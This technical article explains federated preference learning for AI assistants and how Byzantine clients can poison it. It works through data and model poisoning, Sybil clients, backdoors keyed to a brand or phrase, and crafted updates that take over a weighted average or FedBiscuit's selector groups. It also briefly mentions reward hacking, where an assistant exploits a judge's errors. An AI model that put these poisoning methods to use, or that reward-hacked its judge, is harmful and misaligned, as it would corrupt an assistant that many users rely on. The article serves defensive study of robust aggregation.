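# Preference Learning on User Devices with Byzantine Clients

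## How devices learn preferences together, and what a Byzantine client can do

Federated preference learning trains an AI assistant on its users' choices while the record of those choices stays on their own phones and computers. Each device trains a copy of the model on its user's choices and sends the resulting change, called an update, to a server. The server combines the updates from many devices into one new model and sends it back. The general method, federated learning, dates from around 2016. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes production systems at Google, Apple and Meta, with uses including next-word prediction on phone keyboards.

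The server never receives the data behind an update, so its operator cannot directly check whether the update is genuine. A client (a user's device that takes part in the training) may be broken, infected with malware, or owned by someone who wants the assistant to misbehave. Computer scientists call a client Byzantine if it may send anything at all. Few researchers have tested Byzantine clients on federated preference learning. Most of the evidence comes from related systems: image classifiers, keyboards, instruction tuning (training on example requests and good answers), and preference data stored in one place.

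### From one choice to a shared model

Suppose a user asks the assistant on a phone to write a message declining an invitation. The assistant offers two drafts, one curt and one warm, and the user picks the warm one. The phone stores a preference pair $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the request, $y_w$ is the preferred draft and $y_l$ is the rejected draft.

To learn from the pair, the phone needs a rule that connects choices to some measure of quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each reply a number, the reward $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that a person prefers reply 1 to reply 2 at

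$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the rewards matters. If the warm draft has reward 2 and the curt one reward 1, the user picks the warm draft about 73% of the time, and rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same figure.

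A developer can use this formula to fit a reward model, a separate model that scores replies, and then train the assistant to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shorter route. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, by minimising the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \text{where} \quad \hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

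Here $p_{\text{new}}(y)$ is the probability that the model in training answers the request with reply $y$, and $p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the model before preference training. The logarithm of their ratio measures how much more likely the reply has become since then. The reward is this logarithm multiplied by $\beta$, a setting that controls how far the model can move from the reference. The loss is therefore the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the user's choice. Before training, the two models give the same probabilities, so both rewards are zero, each choice has probability 1/2, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693.

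Each training step makes the preferred reply $y_w$ more likely and the rejected reply $y_l$ less likely. The size of the change depends on a weight, $\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)$, which is the probability the model currently gives to $y_l$ being the preferred reply. The weight is therefore larger for pairs the model ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

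Training a whole language model this way is beyond most phones. In 2024 Daly and colleagues reported that practical federated systems could reliably train models with millions of parameters, and that memory and computing power on the device had become the main bottleneck. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters to train. It freezes a weight matrix $W$, adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and trains only $B$ and $A$. For a 768-by-768 matrix, which has 589,824 entries, a rank-8 adapter (eight columns in $B$ and eight rows in $A$) has 12,288, about 2% as many. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) keeps the language model frozen and trains rank-8 adapters along with a few small extra modules. The phone must still hold and run the full model, so LoRA does not remove the memory problem.

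The phone now has an update to send. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the standard way to combine such updates, federated averaging. One round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model $w_t$. Phones typically volunteer only while they are charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
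2. Each chosen client $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples, often passing over them several times, and arrives at its own version $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The client sends back that version or, equivalently, its update $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$.
4. The server takes an average in which each client counts in proportion to its number of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k,$$

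where $n$ is the total number of examples among the chosen clients. A phone with 30 preference pairs counts three times as much as a phone with 10. The new model goes out, the next round begins, and over many rounds the assistant's drafts drift towards what users pick. The common starting point matters. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random settings, the result was poor; with a shared start, the average beat both.

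With DPO in step 2, the procedure becomes federated DPO, which *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses mathematically. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, describe a version in which clients upload only the changes to a LoRA adapter. Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, instead keep the adapter on the device to hold that user's tastes and have clients upload changes to the base model.

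The tests so far are tiny. Jiang and Sarkar used five clients with 120 pairs each and a model of about 82 million parameters. After training, the model ranked roughly 80% of the clients' own training pairs correctly. Jiang and colleagues also simulated five clients, with a still smaller model. When the clients did not synchronise their reference models, the loss stayed at 0.68 to 0.70, close to the value for random guessing. When the server sent every client a fresh reference model every four rounds, the loss fell to about 0.62. All the clients in these tests were honest, so federated DPO can stall even without an attacker.

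### What "Byzantine" means

The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who must agree on a battle plan although some of them may be traitors. The generals stand for computer components, and the traitors stand for components that malfunction and give conflicting information to different parts of a system.

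Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to training in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. Their Byzantine participant can send any list of numbers as its update. It has access to every honest update and to the server's aggregation rule (the function that combines many updates into one), and it can coordinate with other Byzantine participants. The definition also covers stalled processes and computing errors, so a Byzantine participant need not be malicious. McMahan and colleagues had mentioned corrupted updates as a practical problem but left them out of their study.

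This assumption is deliberately pessimistic. A defence that works against arbitrary updates also works against every weaker attack, so the defender need not guess what the attacker will do, but it may be stricter than necessary. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al., 2019), a survey, raises the possibility that an aggregation rule designed only for false data could do better than one built for arbitrary updates.

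### What attackers are after

An attacker may simply want to ruin the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this an availability attack in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It is usually easy to notice because the model gets worse at everything, which lowers ordinary performance measures. NIST adds that in federated learning the attack usually takes a large share of the clients. However, a single client can do it if the server takes a plain average.

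An attacker who wants to promote something would rather leave the assistant working and change its answers on one subject, so that it favours, say, one brand of painkiller or one side in an election. This hardly changes the assistant's overall scores. NIST describes such targeted attacks as "notoriously challenging to defend against".

An attacker may also plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. In the survey's example, a classifier learns to label green cars as birds when the picture contains a small added mark. A backdoor can also work without a mark, so that the classifier labels every green car as a bird. This kind is hard to distinguish from a shift in the model's behaviour on one subject. In an assistant, a backdoor could respond to a rare phrase or a company's name. Kairouz and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker with 10%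 of the devices planted a backdoor even though the server ran anomaly detectors. According to NIST, however, most backdoors fade if the compromised clients stop taking part regularly.

Attackers have poisoned deployed systems that learn from their users. NIST's examples include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted within a day of its release on Twitter in 2016, and attempts to retrain Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails. Neither case involved federated learning, but in both the attackers relied on the system updating itself from what strangers sent it.

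### How they can do it

The least technical method is data poisoning, in which the client follows the training procedure but uses false data. For preference learning this takes no programming, since anyone with the app can tap the worse draft. The DPO gradient makes false pairs more influential as the model learns the honest preference. At the start of training, a pair with its label swapped produces a gradient exactly opposite to the honest pair's, so the two cancel. Suppose the model has since learned to prefer the warm draft by a reward gap of 2. The honest pair now has a weight of about 0.12, because the model already ranks it correctly, while the swapped pair has a weight of about 0.88, because the model's ranking contradicts its label. Even before the server averages the updates, one false pair has about seven times the effect of one honest pair.

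In model poisoning, the attacker skips the training and crafts the update directly, by tampering with the phone's software or with what it transmits. False data can only do harm by changing the update, so every data poisoning attack is a special case of model poisoning. Kairouz and colleagues conjecture that model poisoning is strictly stronger, though they knew of no formal proof. But they also point out that many more clients may be in a position to poison data than to tamper with updates. An attacker doesn't need much inside knowledge to craft an effective update, because the server sends the current model to every client it picks.

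Both methods depend on the number of malicious clients. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) says the success of data poisoning is directly proportional to that number, so poisoning a large system takes a lot of resources. An attacker can add malicious clients with fewer resources by inventing them. Security researchers call fake identities under one controller Sybils. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) explains that if every client has an equal share in the result, an attacker gains influence just by registering more clients.

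Random selection reduces a small attacker's influence but doesn't reliably keep the attacker out. If an attacker controls 100 of a million devices and the server picks 1,000 at random each round, any given round has about a 10% chance of including at least one of the attacker's devices. Over 50 rounds, the chance is above 99%. Whether one appearance is enough for the attack to succeed depends on how the server combines the updates.

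### Why the plain mean fails

Suppose 100 clients with equal weight each send an update for one parameter of the model. Ninety-nine send +0.1 and one sends −100. The sum is 9.9 − 100 = −90.1, so the mean is about −0.90. The parameter moves about nine times as far as the honest updates alone would have moved it, and in the opposite direction.

The attacker can also be exact. To make the mean come out at −5, the Byzantine client needs the total to be −500, so it sends −509.9. Blanchard and colleagues proved the general version. If the server computes any fixed weighted sum $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ of the updates $V_i$, with no weight equal to zero, then a single Byzantine client $n$ can force the result to be any vector $U$ by sending

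$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\Big).$$

The Byzantine client cancels the other clients' contributions and substitutes its own. Adjusting the weights does not help unless the server already knows whose weight to set to zero. A real attacker rarely knows the other clients' updates, but a rough guess at their average is enough to get close to the same result.

Federated averaging is also vulnerable if the server accepts each client's own count of its preference pairs, $n_k$. If 99 clients report 10 pairs each and one falsely reports 9,900, that client gets 91% of the weight. It can then turn the average negative even by sending an ordinary-looking −0.1.

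An update of −100 among values of +0.1 is easy to detect. Norm clipping scales down any update whose length exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 1, the −100 becomes −1 and the mean returns to +0.089. Robust aggregation rules such as Krum, the median and the trimmed mean go further and reduce or remove the influence of outlying values. All these methods work best when honest clients send similar updates.

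When clients are learning preferences, even honest ones often send dissimilar updates. One user likes warm drafts and another likes curt ones, so their updates may point in opposite directions. Researchers call such real differences between clients heterogeneity. Jiang and Sarkar measured it as the average squared distance between each client's gradient and the overall gradient. In their five-client test, it began at about 1,500, dropped to about 350 within ten rounds and ended between 150 and 200. Part of the fall reflects training progress, and five clients is a small sample. If the pattern holds more widely, honest updates differ most early in training, which makes a bad update hardest to detect at that stage.

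Jiang and colleagues think there is a more fundamental problem than noise. A community that sincerely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation could send indistinguishable updates, and Jiang and colleagues write that no existing method can separate the two. This seems right if the server sees only the updates. They suggest checking updates against a small group of trusted clients, but concede that this would only make attacks harder. It would also give the trusted group considerable influence over which preferences count as normal.

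### Privacy measures that hide bad updates

So far the server has at least been able to inspect each update, but there are good privacy reasons to prevent this. McMahan and colleagues noted that in some simple text models, the non-zero entries of an update reveal exactly which words the user typed. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) warns against assuming that updates are anonymous.

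Secure aggregation is cryptography that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not any individual update. Each phone masks its update so that the masks cancel when the server adds everything up. In the example above, the server would receive only −90.1. It could tell that something was wrong, but not which client was responsible. If the Byzantine client sent −3 instead of −100, the server would not notice the attack, because the total would be 6.9, which 100 honest clients with slightly weaker preferences would also produce. The server cannot use the median or similar rules, because they need the separate values. Phones could still clip their own updates, but a Byzantine phone can skip that step. Kairouz and colleagues list this among the limits of the secure aggregation protocols they review, which cannot enforce that clients' inputs are well formed.

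Local differential privacy adds randomness to data before it leaves the device, so that whatever the server receives would have been nearly as likely if the user's data had been different. A phone can add random noise to its update or, for a single preference label, sometimes report the opposite of the user's choice. The noise has to be about as large as the signal, according to Kairouz and colleagues, and is often much larger. If each honest client adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its update of +0.1, about one honest report in 44 falls below −1.9. A Byzantine client that adds no noise and sends −1.9 every time therefore looks, in any one round, like an honest client that happened to draw large negative noise. Averaging over 100 clients reduces the noise to 0.1, which is still as large as the preference the server is trying to learn, so even the total reveals little.

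## FedBis and FedBiscuit: a shared judge trained from users' choices

Clients can train a separate judge that picks the better of two replies, rather than updating the assistant directly. The developer can then use the judge to train the assistant on a server. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built two such systems, FedBis and FedBiscuit, described in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which means training a language model on people's judgements of its replies.

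### A judge that answers A or B

A reward model scores each reply separately, so for every preference pair the phone has to keep two computations in memory until it can compare the scores. FedBis instead uses a binary selector, a language model that reads the request $x$ and both replies, $y_A$ and $y_B$, together and answers with one letter, A or B. The client trains it as an ordinary classifier by minimising the average of $-\log p_\phi(i \mid x, y_A, y_B)$, where $\phi$ denotes the selector's parameters and $i$ is the letter of the reply the user chose. Each client stores every pair twice, once in each order, so that favouring whichever reply comes first does not reduce the loss.

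The rounds follow federated averaging, but the devices train the selector instead of the assistant. After the last round, the server continues without the users' devices. It uses the assistant to generate several replies to each request in its own stock, forms every possible pair of replies (four replies make six pairs), and labels the pairs with the selector. It then runs DPO on these synthetic pairs, so the assistant never trains on a real user's pair.

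### Several judges and a vote

Wu and colleagues see two problems with a single selector. It averages over preferences that may conflict, and the assistant may learn to exploit the selector's mistakes to get its replies chosen without improving them, which is known as reward hacking. FedBiscuit therefore trains an odd number of selectors, each on a group of clients with similar preferences. To save memory, the selectors are LoRA adapters on one shared model.

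1. In a warm-up phase, the server trains the selectors one after another for 50 rounds each. They all start from the same language model and come out different only because different clients happened to take part.
2. The server sends all the selectors to all the clients. Each client tries them on a few of its own pairs that it has kept out of training, and reports the average loss of each selector. The server assigns the client to the selector with the lowest loss.
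3. Some selectors attract too many clients. The server caps the most popular group, moves the surplus clients to selectors that suit them less well, and repeats this until the group sizes differ by at most one.
4. Each sampled client $m$ trains its own group's selector $u$ and sends back its version $\phi_u^m$. The server then sets $\phi_u \leftarrow \phi_u + \sum_m p_m(\phi_u^m - \phi_u)$, where the weights $p_m$ of all the clients, sampled or not, add up to 1.
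5. Every 50 or 100 rounds, depending on the task, the server repeats the grouping.

At the end, the selectors vote on each synthetic pair, and the majority sets the label. A reply that exploits a flaw in one selector is therefore labeled as the better one only if enough other selectors also prefer it. Equal group sizes matter because a selector trained on only a few clients would overfit to them and still have a full vote.

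### What the tests measured

For a summarisation test, Wu and colleagues used 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and treated each of the 53 people who made them as a client. For question answering, they divided 260,814 pairs of answers from the SHP dataset among 200 artificial clients with different mixes of 18 subject areas. The preferred answer in each pair is the one that got more upvotes on Reddit. Because every label comes from a crowd's votes, these clients differ much less in taste than in the subjects they ask about.

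Training ran on data-centre hardware for 500 rounds, with 5 clients sampled per round for summarisation and 10 for question answering. The selectors had 0.5, 2 or 7 billion parameters, and the assistants were Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B. An automated judge then compared the assistants' summaries of 6,553 posts with human-written ones. The table gives the share of comparisons that the assistant won.

| Training method | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2-7B |
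|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| Federated averaging without DPO | 28.7% | 28.2% |
| Federated DPO | 49.0% | 77.0% |
| FedBis, 0.5-billion selector | 86.7% | 89.6% |
| FedBiscuit, three 0.5-billion selectors | 78.5% | 83.3% |
| FedBis, 2-billion selector | 77.3% | 86.2% |
| FedBiscuit, three 2-billion selectors | 83.8% | 91.3% |

The judge clearly helped. Wu and colleagues write that all the baselines lost at least 20% against the untrained model, but this is wrong for federated DPO on LLaMA-2, which matched the untrained model. They say federated DPO did poorly because the clients' pairs contain replies the assistant did not write, whereas the synthetic pairs contain its own replies, which are easier for it to learn from. If so, part of FedBis's advantage comes from using the assistant's own replies and would not depend on the judge being federated.

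The case for several selectors is weaker. At the smallest selector size, one selector did better than three, and three did better than five. Wu and colleagues point out that the people who compared the summaries met regularly to agree on standards, which left few differences for the groups to capture. In question answering, the assistants were compared with GPT-4 on 805 instructions and seldom won. Gemma's win rate rose from 2.4% to at most 4.6% (with FedBis), and LLaMA-2's rose from 4.8% to at most 5.6% (with FedBiscuit). With LLaMA-2, FedBis reached 5.25%, and each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.3 points, so the two methods are hard to tell apart.

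### Where a Byzantine client could get in

Wu and colleagues did not test malicious clients. They suggest secure aggregation to protect clients from the server, but they propose no defence for the server against clients. The weaknesses below therefore come from analysing the published procedure, not from experiments.

The server combines clients' updates into the shared selector with a weighted sum, so a single client that crafts its update can replace the result, as Blanchard and colleagues proved for any such sum. With equal weights, a sampled client in the question-answering test has a weight of 1/10 in a FedBis round, so an attacker multiplies the change it wants by 10. FedBiscuit's update formula keeps most of the old selector, which reduces the same client's weight to 1/200. This slows the progress honest clients make, but the attacker can compensate by multiplying by 200. Norm clipping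 would stop this, but the procedure as described doesn't include it. With 10 of 200 clients sampled in each of 500 rounds, every client takes part about 25 times, so an attacker wouldn't wait long for a chance.

If each client's weight depends on the number of comparisons it reports, a false count would be difficult to spot because honest counts vary widely. In the summarisation data, one honest client had 12,985 comparisons, 14% of the total, and another had only one.

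A captured selector labels pairs of replies for tens of thousands of requests (42,782 posts in the summarisation test), but it can only choose between replies that the assistant has already written. Suppose the attacker wants the assistant to recommend a certain brand of painkiller, which it currently mentions in 5% of relevant replies. When the server generates two replies, exactly one of them mentions the brand in about 9.5% of pairs, and the captured selector can choose that one every time. If the assistant mentions the brand in one reply in a thousand, only 0.2% of pairs are useful to the attacker, and if it never mentions the brand, none are. In federated DPO, by contrast, the attacker's update goes into the assistant's own weights, so it can add behaviour that the assistant never had.

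Before using the finished selector, the server can also test it on public preference pairs with known answers, even if secure aggregation hid every individual update. This should catch a broken selector, but a selector biased on one subject would pass unless the test covered that subject.

The server cannot check the losses that clients report, because the preference pairs used to compute them never leave the device. A Byzantine client can report a loss of zero for the selector it wants to join and a huge loss for the others. It can examine every selector before choosing, since the server sends all of them to every client. It also does not need to be sampled for training, because all clients report losses at each regrouping.

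Wu and colleagues do not specify which clients stay when the server caps a popular group. If those with the lowest losses stay, clients that report falsely low losses always keep their places and push honest clients into groups that suit them less well. The selectors are also nearly alike during the warm-up, so a little manipulation then may be enough to determine which preferences each group will represent.

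Tao, Yang and Kulkarni (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning*, studied this kind of attack mathematically. In their model each honest client picks the group whose model has the lowest loss on its data, while a Byzantine client may name any group and send any vector. The server applies a robust rule, the median or the trimmed mean, within each group. The worst case is that all the attackers join the smallest group. If $\alpha$ is the Byzantine share of all clients and $p$ is the share that belongs to the smallest honest group, the convergence proof for the median needs

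$$\frac{4\alpha}{p} + \text{(other positive terms)} < \frac{1}{2},$$

which means that $\alpha$ must be below $p/8$. For three groups of similar size, this is about 4% of all clients. The limit is what the proof requires, and a real attack may need far more: to control a median, attackers must outnumber the honest members of the group. The theory also assumes a simpler kind of loss function than language models have, and Tao and colleagues tested it on simulated data.

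FedBiscuit's equal group sizes help here because they leave no especially small group for attackers to overrun. Another option is to group clients by the updates they send, so that an attacker has to resemble a group's members to join it. *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (2023) develops a gradient-based version of this grouping. Unless the server keeps checking, an attacker could still behave well until it has been assigned to a group and then attack.

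In a simplified version of FedBiscuit, each client has one vote in its group, the majority of the group decides what its selector prefers, and the majority of selectors decides the label. With 30 clients and a single selector, attackers need 16 votes. With three groups of ten, they need only 12, six in each of two groups. As in gerrymandering, a minority can win if its votes are in the right groups. With 200 clients, attackers need 101 votes against a single selector and 68 against three.

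Attackers can rely on this smaller number of clients only if they can steer which groups they join. If the server assigned the 30 clients to the three groups at random, the chance of 12 attackers splitting six, six and none would be about 1 in 650. But random groups would defeat FedBiscuit's purpose of bringing similar clients together.

The simplified version also overstates the robustness of the real system, in which each group takes a weighted average and one crafted update can control a selector. Two attackers in different groups would then control the vote. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (2021) shows more generally that if a robust rule tolerates $q_0$ bad clients, merging clients into clusters of size $m$ before applying it reduces the tolerance to $q_0/m$, because in the worst case each bad client corrupts its whole cluster. A simple majority vote among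 30 clients can tolerate 14 attackers. With clusters of ten, the formula gives 1.4, so the system tolerates only one.

Capturing even one of the three selectors gives an attacker the deciding vote whenever the two honest ones disagree. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, the attacker decides all of those pairs, which are likely to involve the subjects on which users' tastes differ.

### Federated DPO and the drifting reference

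Federated DPO has no judge and no synthetic pairs. The clients jointly minimise

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathcal{L}_i(\theta;\, p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the DPO loss on client $i$'s own pairs, $\theta$ stands for the assistant's parameters and $w_i$ is the client's share of the data. The loss depends on the reference model as well as on the model in training. Jiang and colleagues call it reference drift when clients use different reference models. For the same assistant and the same reply, clients $i$ and $j$ then compute rewards that differ by

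$$\beta \log \frac{p_{\text{ref},j}(y)}{p_{\text{ref},i}(y)}.$$

To show the danger, they describe two clients with different references whose updates cancel, so training stalls. But these clients also have opposite preferences, and their updates would cancel even with a common reference. In the DPO gradient, the reference affects only the weight of each pair. It can make an honest client's update too large or too small, but it cannot reverse the update's direction.

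Their experiment, in which resetting the reference every four rounds lowered the loss to about 0.62, is also hard to interpret. Training on pooled data reached 0.42. A serverless version in which each client exchanged models with its neighbours and kept its original reference throughout reached 0.55, better than the resets. If each loss is measured against the current reference, losses before and after a reset are not directly comparable, because a model that equals its reference always has a loss of 0.693. The simplest remedy may be to give every device the same reference and keep it frozen, the setting that *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* analyses.

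Resetting the reference model also makes poisoning harder to correct. Suppose attackers have taught the assistant to favour the worse of two replies by a reward gap of 2. An honest pair that contradicts this has a weight of 0.88. If the server then makes the poisoned assistant the new reference, all rewards return to zero and the weight falls to 0.5, so the honest correction is more than 40% weaker. FedBis avoids this problem because the selector's loss involves no reference model and the server runs DPO with a single one.

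### Private adapters and several kinds of user

A majority vote still produces one assistant for everyone, so outvoted users get replies they did not want. Several designs from 2026 give each user something different.

Jiang and Sarkar give a theoretical reason for their private adapters over a shared base. The error bound for federated DPO contains a term proportional to client heterogeneity. At a fixed step size, more rounds of training do not remove this term. A private adapter learns some of what is particular to its user, so the updates to the base should be more alike across users. The adapters also add error, because a device has only a few steps per round to train its adapter. In their tests, the gradients became smaller, but accuracy stayed about the same as without the adapters.

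Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *FedPDPO*, split the model the other way round. Clients keep the base frozen and share and average a LoRA adapter. Each device keeps its own output layer, a small module that adjusts that layer's input features, and a small reward model whose score gap between the two responses is added to DPO's. They first tested ordinary DPO on eleven clients and found that average accuracy fell from 87.2% with similar data to 80.3% with differing data, where individual clients ranged from 60% to 90%. Their design improved average accuracy by up to 4.8% over other methods.

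*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* stays closer to FedBiscuit. Its system, FedVPA-GP, trains one selector and describes each client's taste with a short list of numbers. These numbers adjust the selector's choices and later the assistant's replies. Each client sends the mean and spread of its numbers to the server, which sorts clients into types by their means and shares the means and spreads with other clients to show what tastes exist.

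In the test, half the clients had only pairs about helpfulness and half had only pairs about harmlessness. With 100 clients and Gemma-2B, the new system won 60% of comparisons with an untrained model on helpfulness and 92% on harmlessness. FedBiscuit won 43% and 76%, only slightly more than federated DPO's 41% and 75%. Grouping clients evidently helped FedBiscuit little when the groups disagreed, since every client still got the same assistant.

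None of these three designs came with a test of malicious clients, and all of them average what the clients share. What a poisoned shared part could do to each user is therefore again a matter of analysis. Take Jiang and Sarkar's version. If attackers add a change $P$ to a weight matrix $W$ of the base, a user with adapter $BA$ runs

$$(W + P + BA)\,x$$

on an input $x$. The adapter cancels the poison on that input only if $BAx = -Px$, and the device can learn this only from the user's own pairs. If the poison makes the assistant curt and the user keeps choosing warm drafts, the adapter will probably correct it. If the poison is a backdoor that responds to the name of a medicine, and the user has never asked about that medicine, the adapter has had nothing to learn from. New users have no protection at all, because an adapter starts at zero.

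Private adapters could help poison survive in the base. Once a user's adapter has corrected a fault locally, the user's pairs produce little gradient against that fault, so the device sends little correction to the server. But if the adapters make honest updates to the base more alike, a bad update should stand out more. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

The same limit applies to Zhu and colleagues' private output layers, since each one learns only from its user's pairs. These layers also make testing harder, because the developer can examine the shared adapter but never sees the private layers that users run with it. A fault may appear only when the two are combined.

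In FedVPA-GP, a Byzantine client can report any preferences it chooses. It could claim to be one type of user and try to poison the selector's behaviour for that type alone, leaving other users' replies mostly unchanged. A developer who tests the assistant with an average profile might then find nothing wrong.

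## Krum, the median and the trimmed mean: aggregation that tolerates bad updates

A robust aggregation rule limits how far any one client can move the result, which a plain average does not. If at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine, the result stays near what the honest clients sent. To achieve this, the rule must discount unusual updates, including those from honest users with unusual tastes.

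### Norm clipping

With norm clipping, which shortens every update longer than a limit $C$, the server's average becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \,\min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\Big).$$

After clipping, each Byzantine client adds a vector no longer than $C$ to the sum, so $f$ of them contribute at most $fC/n$ to the mean of $n$ updates. With 10 attackers among 1,000 clients and $C=1$, they contribute at most 0.01 per round. The bound holds regardless of the honest clients' data, and clipping requires little more server computation than averaging.

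Suppose five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, and two attackers send −10. The honest mean is 1.04, but the mean of all seven is about −2.11. Clipping at $C=1.2$ changes each −10 to −1.2 and raises the mean to 0.40. The model then moves in the right direction, but less than half as far as it would with only the honest clients. Lowering $C$ to 0.5 shrinks the honest updates too, and the mean falls to 0.21. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, recommend a limit just high enough to leave typical honest updates unchanged.

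Small contributions also add up. At 0.01 per round, the ten attackers can move a parameter by 5 over 500 rounds if no other updates counteract the change. Honest clients' updates will counteract it if it affects everyday replies, but probably not if it affects only a rare phrase.

A variant called centred clipping limits each update's distance from a guess $v$ at the average, such as the previous round's result, rather than its distance from zero. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the formula as $v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (u_i - v)\min(1, \tau/\lVert u_i - v\rVert)$, where $\tau$ is the limit.

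### Medians, trimmed means and Krum

Other rules try to keep outlying updates out of the result altogether.

- The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately and outputs the middle value.
- The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values and averages the remaining $n-2f$.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, treated as whole vectors. It has no closed formula, so the server approaches it in repeated steps.
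- Krum outputs one client's update unchanged, choosing the one with the closest neighbours.

In the example, the sorted values are −10, −10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The median is the fourth, 1.0, and for a single parameter the geometric median is the same. With $f=2$, the trimmed mean drops both attackers' values and the two highest honest values, then averages the rest to get (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0)/3, or about 0.97.

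Blanchard and colleagues define the Krum score of client $i$ as the sum of squared distances from its update to the $n-f-2$ nearest others, here three. An update of 1.0 has neighbours at 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1, so its score is 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The scores of 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2 are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09. An attacker at −10 has the other attacker at distance zero, but its score also includes two honest updates about 11 away, which bring it to about 240. Krum picks 1.0 because it has the lowest score.

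Krum scores each update only by its distances to its nearest neighbours because two attackers could exploit a rule that used distances to all the others. The update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others is always the one closest to the overall mean, which the attackers can move. If one sends −100 and the other sends −15.8, the mean of all seven values is also −15.8, so the server would pick the second attacker's update. Under Krum, −15.8 scores badly because its three nearest neighbours are honest updates that are far away.

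Krum requires $n > 2f+2$. Among any client's $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, at least $n-2f-2$ are honest, and the condition ensures that this is at least one. An attacker's update therefore can't get a good score unless it is close to some honest update. Krum can tolerate two attackers among seven clients, and 48 among 100.

The proof asks for more than numbers. Blanchard and colleagues assume that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, and that the noise in an honest update is small compared with the true gradient $g$:

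$$\sqrt{2\Big(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\Big)}\;\cdot\sqrt{d}\,\sigma \;<\; \lVert g\rVert,$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\sigma$ the noise in each. For 100 clients and 10 attackers the square root on the left is about 21, so the total noise must be below a twenty-first of the gradient's length. Larger batches reduce the noise, but a phone with 30 preference pairs has no large batches. The condition also gets harder to meet as training nears its end and the gradient shrinks.

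Krum compares every pair of updates, so its running time grows with $n^2 d$. For 1,000 clients, that means about half a million distances per round. It also discards all the honest updates but one. Multi-Krum instead averages the $m$ updates with the best scores. With $m=5$ in the example, it averages the five honest values and returns 1.04.

### Measuring robustness

Different proofs once used different notions of robustness, which made the rules hard to compare. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed the definition that later work has adopted. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any updates $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any set $S$ of $n-f$ clients,

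$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar x_S\rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i - \bar x_S\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the mean over $S$. The squared error of the output can be at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. The server doesn't know which clients are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every set that might be the honest one.

In the example, the honest variance is 0.0104. Krum and the median each have a squared error of about 0.15 times that variance, and the trimmed mean has about 0.5 times. The plain mean's squared error is more than 950 times the variance, and it has no upper limit because the attackers could have sent any value, such as −1,000.

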